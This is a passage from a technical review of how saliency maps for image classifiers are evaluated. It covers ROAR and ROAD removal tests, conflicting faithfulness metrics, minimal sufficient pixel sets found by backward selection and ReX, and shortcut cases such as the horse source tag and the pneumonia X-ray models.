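Suppose a network recognises bicycles only by their front wheels. If the front wheels were erased from every photograph, it would no longer recognise bicycles, but a new network trained on the edited photographs could learn to use the rear wheels and do just as well. ROAR would then show no drop in accuracy, even though the map correctly showed what the original network relied on. ROAR measures whether the data still contain enough information for a new network, not how much the original network relied on the erased pixels.

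Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the original one, and that redundant pixels can hide a drop in accuracy. They argue that a drop is still good evidence that the original network used the removed pixels. This seems right for a dataset as a whole, because if new networks can't match the original accuracy without those pixels, the original probably needed them. But the absence of a drop doesn't show that the original ignored them.

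Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test on artificial data. All 16 features contain the same noise in different amounts, and four also contain the signal that determines the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, because it correctly identified a bad ranking.

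The ranking was a poor description of where the signal is. But the 12 features are suppressors, like the noise-only pixel in the section on mathematical results. A linear model fitted to these data uses them to cancel the noise in the other four features, so the original model did rely on them, and the early drop correctly measured that reliance. After retraining, the new models could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features.

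ROAR also can't show whether a model relied on twenty particular pixels in one photograph, because it averages a method's results over a whole dataset and its smallest step removes 10% of every image.

### ROAD: filling the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a different flaw in retraining, which is that the shape or position of the erased region can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the researcher erases it. A retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the erased region. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a bad score.

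They describe the problem with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells one about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and z the image after filling the holes. Then

I(z; C) = I(C; z | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | z)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image.

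In the left-or-right example, erasing the object leaves no information in the remaining pixels, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. If the holes are visible, the filled image already reveals the mask, so the third term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the retrained network can reach 100% accuracy. If the filling hides the holes perfectly, knowing the mask would add 1 bit, so the third term is 1. The total is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy falls to 50%, as it should.

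Rong and colleagues therefore try to make the removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. With ROAR, the ranking of integrated gradients and two smoothed variants depended heavily on whether the researchers removed the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD gave much more consistent rankings. The researchers also found that filling in pixels this way let them skip retraining with little change in the results, which cut computation by up to 99%.

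ROAD does not retrain the model, so it tests the original one and is better suited to a question about reliance. But the way it fills in removed pixels creates a problem for small sets of them. If one pixel of a white wall is missing, its neighbours restore it almost exactly, so almost no information is lost. Removing twenty scattered pixels may therefore cause no drop under ROAD, even though changing them to black would alter the decision. These results are compatible, because the model can be sensitive to blackening pixels whose original content is predictable from their surroundings.

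Researchers are still looking for more realistic replacements for removed pixels. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* describes two further tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, as ways to make evaluation more robust to out-of-distribution inputs. Its own method generates a new input without the content in question, which avoids leaving a hole.

### Different measures, different winners

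The measures can give conflicting results even when the model and the replacement are fixed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge filter on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, and compared each map's pixel order with 100 random orders.

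When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input doing worst.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little that the model needs. Second, gradient times input and DeepSHAP can give negative attributions, so "least important first" starts with the pixels that count most strongly against the class, and these may matter a great deal. On images that the model classified with a confidence of at most 0.8, both methods did better than random in this order.

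They also checked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same way from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge filter, because the filter's consistently low rank had raised the agreement.

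When agreement is low, we can infer little about a method's map for a particular photograph from its average result. Low agreement doesn't prove that the measures are wrong, because one method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong rather than as a general finding.

Some of this disagreement could come from noise or from unfamiliar images. Shanklin and colleagues show that it can occur without either. Their model has four features, each present or absent, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

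| Explanation | Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, so any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, A scores better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency.

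A does well on infidelity because the measure here removes one feature at a time, and A's attributions equal the resulting drops in score exactly. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so A does badly on sufficiency. Removing only feature 3 lowers the score by 2, and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. This is because the two features can largely replace each other, much like the two inputs in the max(x₁, x₂) example.

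Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show about the model, so people have to justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation. With a concentrated map, the claim being made usually indicates which measure to use. Sufficiency tests the claim that a few pixels are enough for the decision, and comprehensiveness tests the claim that the model would have decided differently without them. Testing the claim that the model uses nothing else requires both measures.

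### Testing maps against simple controls

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built detectors for fully AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. With strict controls, they examined whether a saliency map could serve as evidence when a platform rejects a photograph. They used real photographs with a local AI edit only as an additional test, and had not trained the detectors to find them.

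They require that removing the pixels a map highlights lower the detector's score more than removing those highlighted by the best trivial control. The controls are a random map, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge filter. The 95% confidence interval for the map's advantage must be entirely above zero, and the result should hold for more than one way of replacing the removed pixels.

They tested two detectors. The first had learned to recognise traces of file compression, and it classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. They trained the second on real and fake images that had been given the same final compression, and it flagged 75 of 200 edited photographs. The table shows how much better some of the maps did than a random map, measured by AOPC with removed pixels replaced by blur.

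| Map | First detector, edited photographs | Second detector, edited photographs | Second detector, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | −0.06 (−0.47 to 0.32) | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | −0.18 (−0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Integrated gradients | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.13) | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
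| Grad-CAM | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Centre blob | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.55) | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

On the first detector, no map beat the random one for edited photographs. On the second, 12 of 17 maps beat it for edited photographs and 8 of 17 for fully generated images. The 17 include the centre blob and the edge filter, neither of which beat the random map. Most of the methods that succeeded on the second detector had failed on the first, so faults in the methods can't fully explain their failure there.

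Kuturin and colleagues explain that the first detector's output was saturated. It was a nearly constant "real" for almost every edited photograph, so removing pixels could reveal little. The confidence intervals fit this explanation, since for the four saliency methods in the table they are about six to thirteen times as wide as on the second detector. A removal test can therefore fail because the model hardly reacted to the image. The first check is whether blurring the whole image changes the score at all.

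The successes are also tentative. The researchers used only blur on the second detector, so no map has yet met their requirement of succeeding with more than one replacement. Occlusion itself works by blurring patches, which may give it an advantage in a test that also uses blur. On the first detector, using the mean colour instead of blur changed the advantage of one region-based method from −0.755 to 2.359, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the change may be noise.

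The removal test was also easier to pass than its rule suggests. The study treats the random map as the best trivial control, but the centre blob did slightly better on edited photographs, by 0.037. Two of the 12 successful maps beat the random map by only 0.045 and 0.051, so they might not have passed against the blob.

A more realistic filling isn't available for this task because, as Kuturin and colleagues point out, painting over a region with an image generator would add the traces that the detector is meant to find. The best replacement depends on what the model has learned to detect, as it did in Schlegel and Hänsch's radar images, where the dark filling resembled water.

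The study also measured how well each map overlapped with the region the editing tool was asked to change. The centre blob scored 0.462 and occlusion only 0.256, because many of the edits were near the middle of the image. One of the researchers' own methods passed the removal test on both sets of images but overlapped with the edits less than a random map did (0.138 compared with 0.170). Overlap with the region a person would expect is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a map has found the pixels that affect the score.

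## How few pixels are enough: studies of minimal sufficient sets

Researchers can search directly for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a model's decision, instead of testing the pixels that a saliency map highlights. These searches often find sets that cover less than 5% of an image, so a model can decide from very few pixels. But the sets depend heavily on how the search is done, and one image can contain several such sets.

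### Backward selection

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for a minimal set of pixels S that satisfies

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicted for the full image, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. They mask pixels with the mean colour of the dataset. The search has four steps:

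1. Mask each remaining pixel on its own and record the probability.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and keep a record of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

A 32 × 32 image takes about 525,000 runs of the network. A 299 × 299 photograph would take about 4 billion, so for ImageNet the researchers use a faster version that ranks pixels by a gradient and masks 100 at a time.

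The last step checks that the set is sufficient, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a model outputs "bicycle" when pixel A is visible, or when B and C both are. Masking any one of the three leaves the output unchanged, so the search has to break a tie. If it masks A first, it ends with B and C, although A alone is sufficient.

### Networks that keep their accuracy on 5% of the pixels

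Carter and colleagues applied this search to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 0.99, the sets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. The researchers then kept only the top 5% of pixels (51 of 1,024) in every test image. A ResNet18 classified these subsets with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images. With 51 random pixels, its accuracy was no better than chance.

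Four people who tried to classify such subsets were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that a network assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

The main finding is how few pixels the networks need to reproduce their predictions. The search method almost guarantees that they keep their accuracy, because it looks for pixels that support the class the network has already predicted. The network therefore mostly repeats its predictions, including the wrong ones.

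The difference between people and networks is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the pixels to suit one particular network. When they gave one ResNet18's subsets to other networks, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8% for a second ResNet18, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. Those figures are much closer to the human score than to the first network's, though the comparison is rough because the people saw subsets from earlier versions of the networks. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns can support the same predictions, and that the training data do not determine which ones a network learns.

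### Does the selection leak the label?

Carter and colleagues also trained and tested new networks on just the selected 5% of pixels in each image. These networks did nearly as well as networks trained on full images, while networks trained on random 5% subsets reached 50% to 54% accuracy. The researchers take this as proof that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset.

But the selection of pixels may itself have revealed the label, as the shape of an erased region can in ROAR. A new network might learn to infer the original network's prediction from which pixels were selected.

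Suppose the task is to classify images of 1,024 black and white pixels by which color is more common. One image has 520 white pixels and 504 black ones. The original network classifies it as white, and the search keeps 51 pixels that support this answer, all of them white. For an image with slightly more black, it keeps 51 black pixels. A new network can then classify every image correctly from a single visible pixel, because the pixels were selected to match an answer that the original network computed from the whole image. If the 51 pixels were chosen at random, their majority color would match the image's only about 55% of the time.

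As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class rather than the true one, which stops the selection from revealing the right answer when the original network was wrong. But the prediction is right for more than nine images in ten, so revealing it is nearly as useful as revealing the true label.

Their own results point to a leak. The table shows the accuracy of new networks by the source of their training pixels:

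| New network | Full images | Subsets chosen by ResNet20 | Subsets chosen by ResNet18 | Subsets chosen by VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

A new network's accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. A ResNet20 was more accurate with 5% of the pixels, chosen by a ResNet18, than with the full images. On corrupted test images, its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.1%, which is the ResNet18's own accuracy on them. The ResNet18 dropped to the ResNet20's level when it was trained on the ResNet20's subsets. These results are hard to explain unless the new networks were largely recovering the first network's predictions from the pixels it chose.

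A leak would also explain why new networks can learn from subsets that existing networks fail to recognise. Only the new networks are trained on these subsets, so only they can learn how the selected pixels correspond to the labels.

The ImageNet results fit this explanation too. An Inception v3 trained on the selected 10% of pixels named the right class 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for one trained on a random 10%. But the right class was among its top five guesses only 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for random pixels. The selected pixels seem to convey the first network's top answer and little else about the picture.

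Random subsets cannot leak a prediction, so accuracy on them better measures how much information a few pixels hold. They still hold a lot, since 51 random pixels support about 50% accuracy with ten classes. Running the search for a randomly assigned class on each image would test for leakage directly. If a new network could recover the random class from the resulting subsets, that information would have to come from how the pixels were selected.

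### How the search decides where the pixels are

For the ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images. Carter and colleagues traced this to ties in the search rather than to a shortcut at the border. When masking any of several pixels had the same effect, their program chose between them in a fixed order. When they added random noise of about a millionth to the network's outputs to break the ties differently, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

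The faster search has a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, it found sets near the edges of images for networks whose sets lay elsewhere under the full search. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every set passed the sufficiency test, so the maps do show what is enough for the network. But they also used the faster search on an Inception v3, found that its sufficient pixels in ImageNet photographs lay mostly along the borders, and inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. That inference is weaker because some of the pattern may come from the search.

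In Inception v3, the search often removed the most salient pixels first, because the network could keep its confidence without them. A concentrated saliency map and a minimal sufficient set can therefore highlight different pixels in the same image.

### ReX: refining regions by responsibility

ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, starts from large regions instead of single pixels:

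1. Divide the image at random into four regions.
2. Mask every combination of regions and run the model on each result.
3. Assign responsibility to the regions according to which combinations preserve the label.
4. Split the regions in the successful combinations into smaller ones and repeat.
5. Do all this 20 times from different random divisions, and combine the results into one map.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

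A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group that includes the pixel, changes the decision when masked, and has no redundant members. In the toy models from the first section, each input has a responsibility of 1 if the model needs both inputs and ½ if either one is enough. Computing exact responsibilities is not feasible for photographs, so ReX estimates them.

ReX has no confidence threshold by default. It stops as soon as the original label is the model's top answer again, and with 1,000 classes the top answer can have a very low probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph of a washbasin that a ResNet50 classifies with a confidence of 0.6. When the model is given only ReX's sufficient set, its confidence is 0.04.

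For an Inception v3, Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence using backward selection. ReX needed 23.9% in a later study, even though it had to meet only the weaker requirement of recovering the label. The two studies used different photographs, and Carter and colleagues included only those that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence. The searches also differ, since backward selection can pick scattered pixels from anywhere in the image, while ReX works inwards from connected regions. Both results are upper limits on the size of the smallest set, and a better search might find a smaller one.

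### Fifteen ImageNet models compared

The later study, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), applied ReX to 15 models from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average set size as a share of the image. The ranges cover the three models in each family, and the last two columns average over those models.

| Family | Set size | Accuracy | Set size when correct | Set size when wrong |
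|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% | 23.4% | 26.6% |

EVA Giant, a billion-parameter transformer, needed only 5.4% of the image, while the much older Inception models needed about 24%. Kelly and colleagues describe the large models as "myopic" and suggest that their small sets may indicate overfitting.

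The table doesn't support this very well, because the models with the smallest sets are among the most accurate. Kelly and colleagues also offer another explanation, which seems more likely. ReX tests models on mostly masked images, so a model that handles masking well can recognise an object from a smaller piece than one that doesn't. Set size would then partly measure how well a model handles masking, rather than how much of an ordinary photograph it uses.

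The study also compared where the sets lie, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in set A + pixels in set B)

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It averaged 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of each family, on photographs that all of them classified correctly. In a photograph of a seashell, a ResNet-152 used a completely different region from the other models.

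Dice values are hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. EVA Giant and Inception V4 had the lowest value, 0.14. Their sets for correct answers averaged 5.2% and 22.4% of the image, and at those sizes Dice could reach only 0.38 even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one. A value of 0.14 then means that about 37% of EVA Giant's pixels are also in Inception V4's set, compared with 22% for random placement. The models agree more than they would by chance, but some of that agreement could come from the object's position, since two sets that both lie on the seashell will tend to overlap.

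### Do mistakes need fewer pixels or more?

Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. They suggest that networks make mistakes when they rely on a few misleading pixels. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite for all 15 models. After allowing for differences in the models' accuracy, they estimate that the sets for wrong answers are larger by 2.6% of the image. For EVA Giant, the average rises from 5.2% of the image for correct answers to 6.5% for wrong ones, an increase of a quarter.

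Masking is unlikely to be the reason, because both studies normalised the images and then replaced pixels with zero, which is usually close to the mean colour. The stopping rules are a more likely reason. For example, a model might label a photograph of a grey fox "hyena" with a probability of 0.40 and give "grey fox" 0.35. ReX has to restore enough pixels to keep "hyena" ahead of "grey fox", which may take a large set because the probabilities are close. Backward selection with a threshold of 0.99 would exclude this photograph because the model's confidence is too low. Kelly and colleagues did not adjust for the model's confidence in each image, so photographs like this one could account for their result.

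That still does not explain the smaller sets in the earlier study. Carter and colleagues found that the network was less confident on misclassified images, which should have made those sets larger. The types of image may matter, since CIFAR-10 has ten very different classes and ImageNet has many similar ones. Some ImageNet mistakes are also debatable, such as "television" for a picture labelled "home theater".

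The mix of classes could matter as well. In Carter and colleagues' results for Inception v3, the average set size ranged from 1.1% of the image for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. If a network's mistakes fall mostly into classes with small sets, the average set for mistakes will be small regardless of what caused the mistakes. Running both searches on the same models and photographs, with mistakes matched to correct answers by class and confidence, would help separate these explanations.

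### Why one image can have several sufficient sets

If either wheel of a bicycle is enough for a model to label an image "bicycle", the model's rule is a list of alternatives, such as "front wheel, or rear wheel, or frame and saddle together". Each alternative corresponds to a minimal sufficient set.

An image can have very many minimal sufficient sets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green. If an image has ten pixels and all are green, any five are sufficient and no four are, so there are 252 minimal sets. At most two of these sets can be disjoint, meaning they share no pixels.

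In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for different minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient group of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. When they instead added patches in the order given by Grad-CAM, ten patches were enough for only about half of the photographs.

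Their figures for the number of disjoint groups are inconsistent. With the widest search, the average in one table is 1.87 groups per photograph and the most common number is two, but in another table 79% of photographs have only one.

Chockler and colleagues have clearer counts from MULTEX, an extension of ReX that searches from many starting points. They applied it to a ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet photographs, and allowed no overlap between the sets:

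| Requirement for a sufficient set | One set | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label is the top answer | 8% | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| Same, with at least 90% of the original confidence | 52% | 31% | 12% | 4% |

Many photographs have more than one set under both rules, but the stricter rule cuts their share from 92% to 48%. Some images may have only one set under any reasonable rule. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of its brain scans or photographs of skin lesions had more than one. This makes sense if the evidence for a diagnosis is all in one place.

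Looking at several sets can expose problems that you could miss with only one. In a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "tennis racket", MULTEX found two sets that include part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. The problem appears only in a third set, which shows part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25.

Shitole and colleagues showed people several sufficient sets, together with the effect of deleting patches from them. The study's 100 participants judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph the network would classify more confidently. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), this display raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single heatmaps from Grad-CAM and another method did not improve it significantly. The article suggests that a single heatmap misled people into focusing on one explanation.

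*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) combines sufficient sets across many images. It keeps the 90% rule but uses irregular segments instead of a grid, and blurs everything outside the set. Rathore and Tadepalli found three sufficient sets in one photograph of a bee-eater. The method then names the body parts in each set and looks for a short list of combinations, such as head, wing and beak, that covers as many images of the class as possible. They caution that the same combination could hold for several classes, so it describes what is enough to keep a label but not how the model tells two kinds of bird apart.

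### Complete explanations: adding necessity

A sufficient set of pixels may not be necessary, so Kelly and Chockler define a complete explanation as a set that is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both.

Their program adds pixels to a set in order of responsibility. After each addition, it runs the model on two images, one showing only the pixels in the set and the other showing only the rest. It stops when the model gives the original label to the first image but not the second. Users can also require a minimum confidence.

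Suppose an image has three disjoint sufficient sets of 20 pixels each, and that revealing more of the image never changes the label once a sufficient set is visible. A complete explanation must contain one whole sufficient set. It must also include at least one pixel from each of the other two, because otherwise masking the explanation would leave a sufficient set intact. The explanation therefore needs at least 22 pixels.

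Some methods depend on monotonicity, the assumption that a sufficient set stays sufficient when more pixels or points are added. *MiSS* (2026) assumes this in finding minimal sufficient sets for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers can violate it. In their example, a few pixels are enough for a ResNet50 to label a photograph "ladybug". Revealing a handful more (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the model labels the full photograph "ladybug" again.

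A set of pixels may be sufficient only when the other pixels are masked in a particular way. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the label has to stay the same under several kinds of masking, such as placing the pixels on top of another photograph. In their experiments, though, they always masked with zeros.

In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete explanation covers the muzzle. When those pixels are removed, a ResNet50 classifies the image as a guenon, another kind of monkey. The network seems to rely on the muzzle to distinguish the kind of monkey, while the rest of the image is enough to show that the animal is a monkey.

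Kelly and Chockler also measured how many pixels a complete explanation needs to match the original confidence to four decimal places. Across three models, ReX needed about 4% of the image for a sufficient set and 53% for a complete explanation. When they ranked the pixels with LIME instead, the figures were 14% and 54%.

Matching the original confidence exactly can require adding pixels that make the model less certain, so it doesn't follow that the models use half of every image. In the washbasin photograph, the complete explanation had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the original 0.6. Lowering it to 0.6 required restoring pixels until 82% of the image was visible.

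### What a tiny sufficient set proves about a model

A sufficient set of 20 pixels shows that, under the masking used, the model can give this label without the content of the other pixels. This refutes the claim that the model needs the whole object. The result applies only to the image, mask and threshold tested, and *MiSS* states similar limits for its own sets.

If 20 pixels alone are enough for a model to produce a label, that doesn't prove they produced it in the original photograph. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bicycle" if it detects a bicycle frame, and uses a red reflector only if it detects no frame. The reflector alone is then sufficient for "bicycle", but the model doesn't use it in a photograph that shows the frame. A removal test would show this, because repainting the reflector wouldn't change the label.

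A strange-looking sufficient set does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. In a photograph of a giant panda, Carter and colleagues found a sufficient set that included bamboo. If the model has learned that bamboo means "panda", it should give that label to ordinary photographs of bamboo without a panda. If it doesn't, the set may produce the label only as a pattern of dots on a grey background.

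The search itself can produce such patterns. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 51 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, and backward selection tests hundreds of thousands of masked images to find a set that works. A useful control would be to run the same search for a class the model did not predict. If 51 pixels from a photograph of a dog can also produce a confident "airplane", then finding 51 that produce "dog" is weak evidence of why the model recognised the dog.

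## Cases from image benchmarks, hospital models and vision transformers

The best-known case of a saliency map exposing a shortcut in a real model involves photographs of horses. Editing the photographs provided the evidence that the model relied on the highlighted pixels, though people often describe the case as a success for the map. Medical researchers have since found similar shortcuts in models that read chest X-rays. In vision transformers, by contrast, attention maps can peak on patches of empty background whose content matters very little.

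### The source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises an image's local texture and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. On horses, average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse photographs above the rest) was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network, so the test scores did not reveal that the two worked differently.

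The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider. On some photographs, the Fisher vector model's map concentrated on the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. The researchers then checked the dataset and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright mark, and the benchmark's organisers and participants had missed the tags for years.

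Two edits tested whether the Fisher vector model used the tag:

- The researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph. The model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed.
- They added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The model now detected a horse, which it hadn't done in the same picture without the tag.

The first edit shows that the tag was necessary for the model's decision on that photograph. The second shows that the tag could also produce a wrong answer, although the green meadow, a likely place for a horse, may have contributed. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate both edits with individual photographs. Adding the tag to hundreds of photographs from every class, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted signals, would show how often it changes the answer.

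The tag can't explain all of the model's success with horses, since four-fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. On many of those, the maps highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition.

### Finding shortcuts by clustering maps

Looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps:

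1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Look for clusters of linked maps, and inspect examples from each cluster.

To estimate the number of clusters, SpRAy uses the graph Laplacian L = D − W. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal matrix D holds each map's number of links. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate clusters. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the jump after the second one still points to two clusters. (In practice, the researchers used a normalised version of L.)

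SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector model's horse maps: horse and rider, hurdles and similar context, a tag in portrait pictures, and a tag in landscape pictures. Researchers had already noticed the tag when inspecting maps by hand, so here the clustering recovered a known shortcut.

Using SpRAy, the researchers made a new discovery: the convolutional network used the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. The network only accepts square images, so they had filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one cluster of maps highlighted it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used it.

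Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a network trained to play the video game Pinball. After long training, its saliency maps focused on the few pixels showing the high-scoring switches, and not on the flippers. During play, the network never used the flippers, but nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a switch. This behaviour is consistent with the maps, but only altering the switch's pixels would show that the network relied on them. Clark and colleagues point out that the informative objects in such games often contrast sharply with a uniform background, so a map that only highlighted prominent features would also look convincing.

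### What the watermark results put in doubt

Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment partly as a test of the horse case and used the same LRP settings. Their maps gave a watermark about twice the average importance whether or not it predicted the class, so a bright tag on an LRP map is weak evidence of a shortcut. The same doubt applies to the clusters, because if a fifth of the photographs have a prominent tag near the same corner, maps that highlight prominent features could form a "tag" cluster even for a model that ignores tags.

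The convolutional network's maps make this explanation less likely for the horse photographs. If the tag's prominence had been the main cause, the network's maps of the same pictures should have highlighted it too, but they didn't form separate clusters for the tag. Neither did the pictures themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models. But the network's maps came from LRP-αβ, which also favoured the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment, so the choice of rule doesn't obviously explain why those maps left out the tag.

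None of this affects the evidence from the edits. The Fisher vector model's answer changed when only the tag was changed, and that result doesn't depend on a saliency map. I think the finding that the model relied on the tag therefore still holds. Clark and colleagues cast doubt on the broader lesson many people took from it, that a highlighted watermark is enough to show reliance.

### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

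Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested them on new images from the same source and on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia:

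| Training images | New images from the same source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

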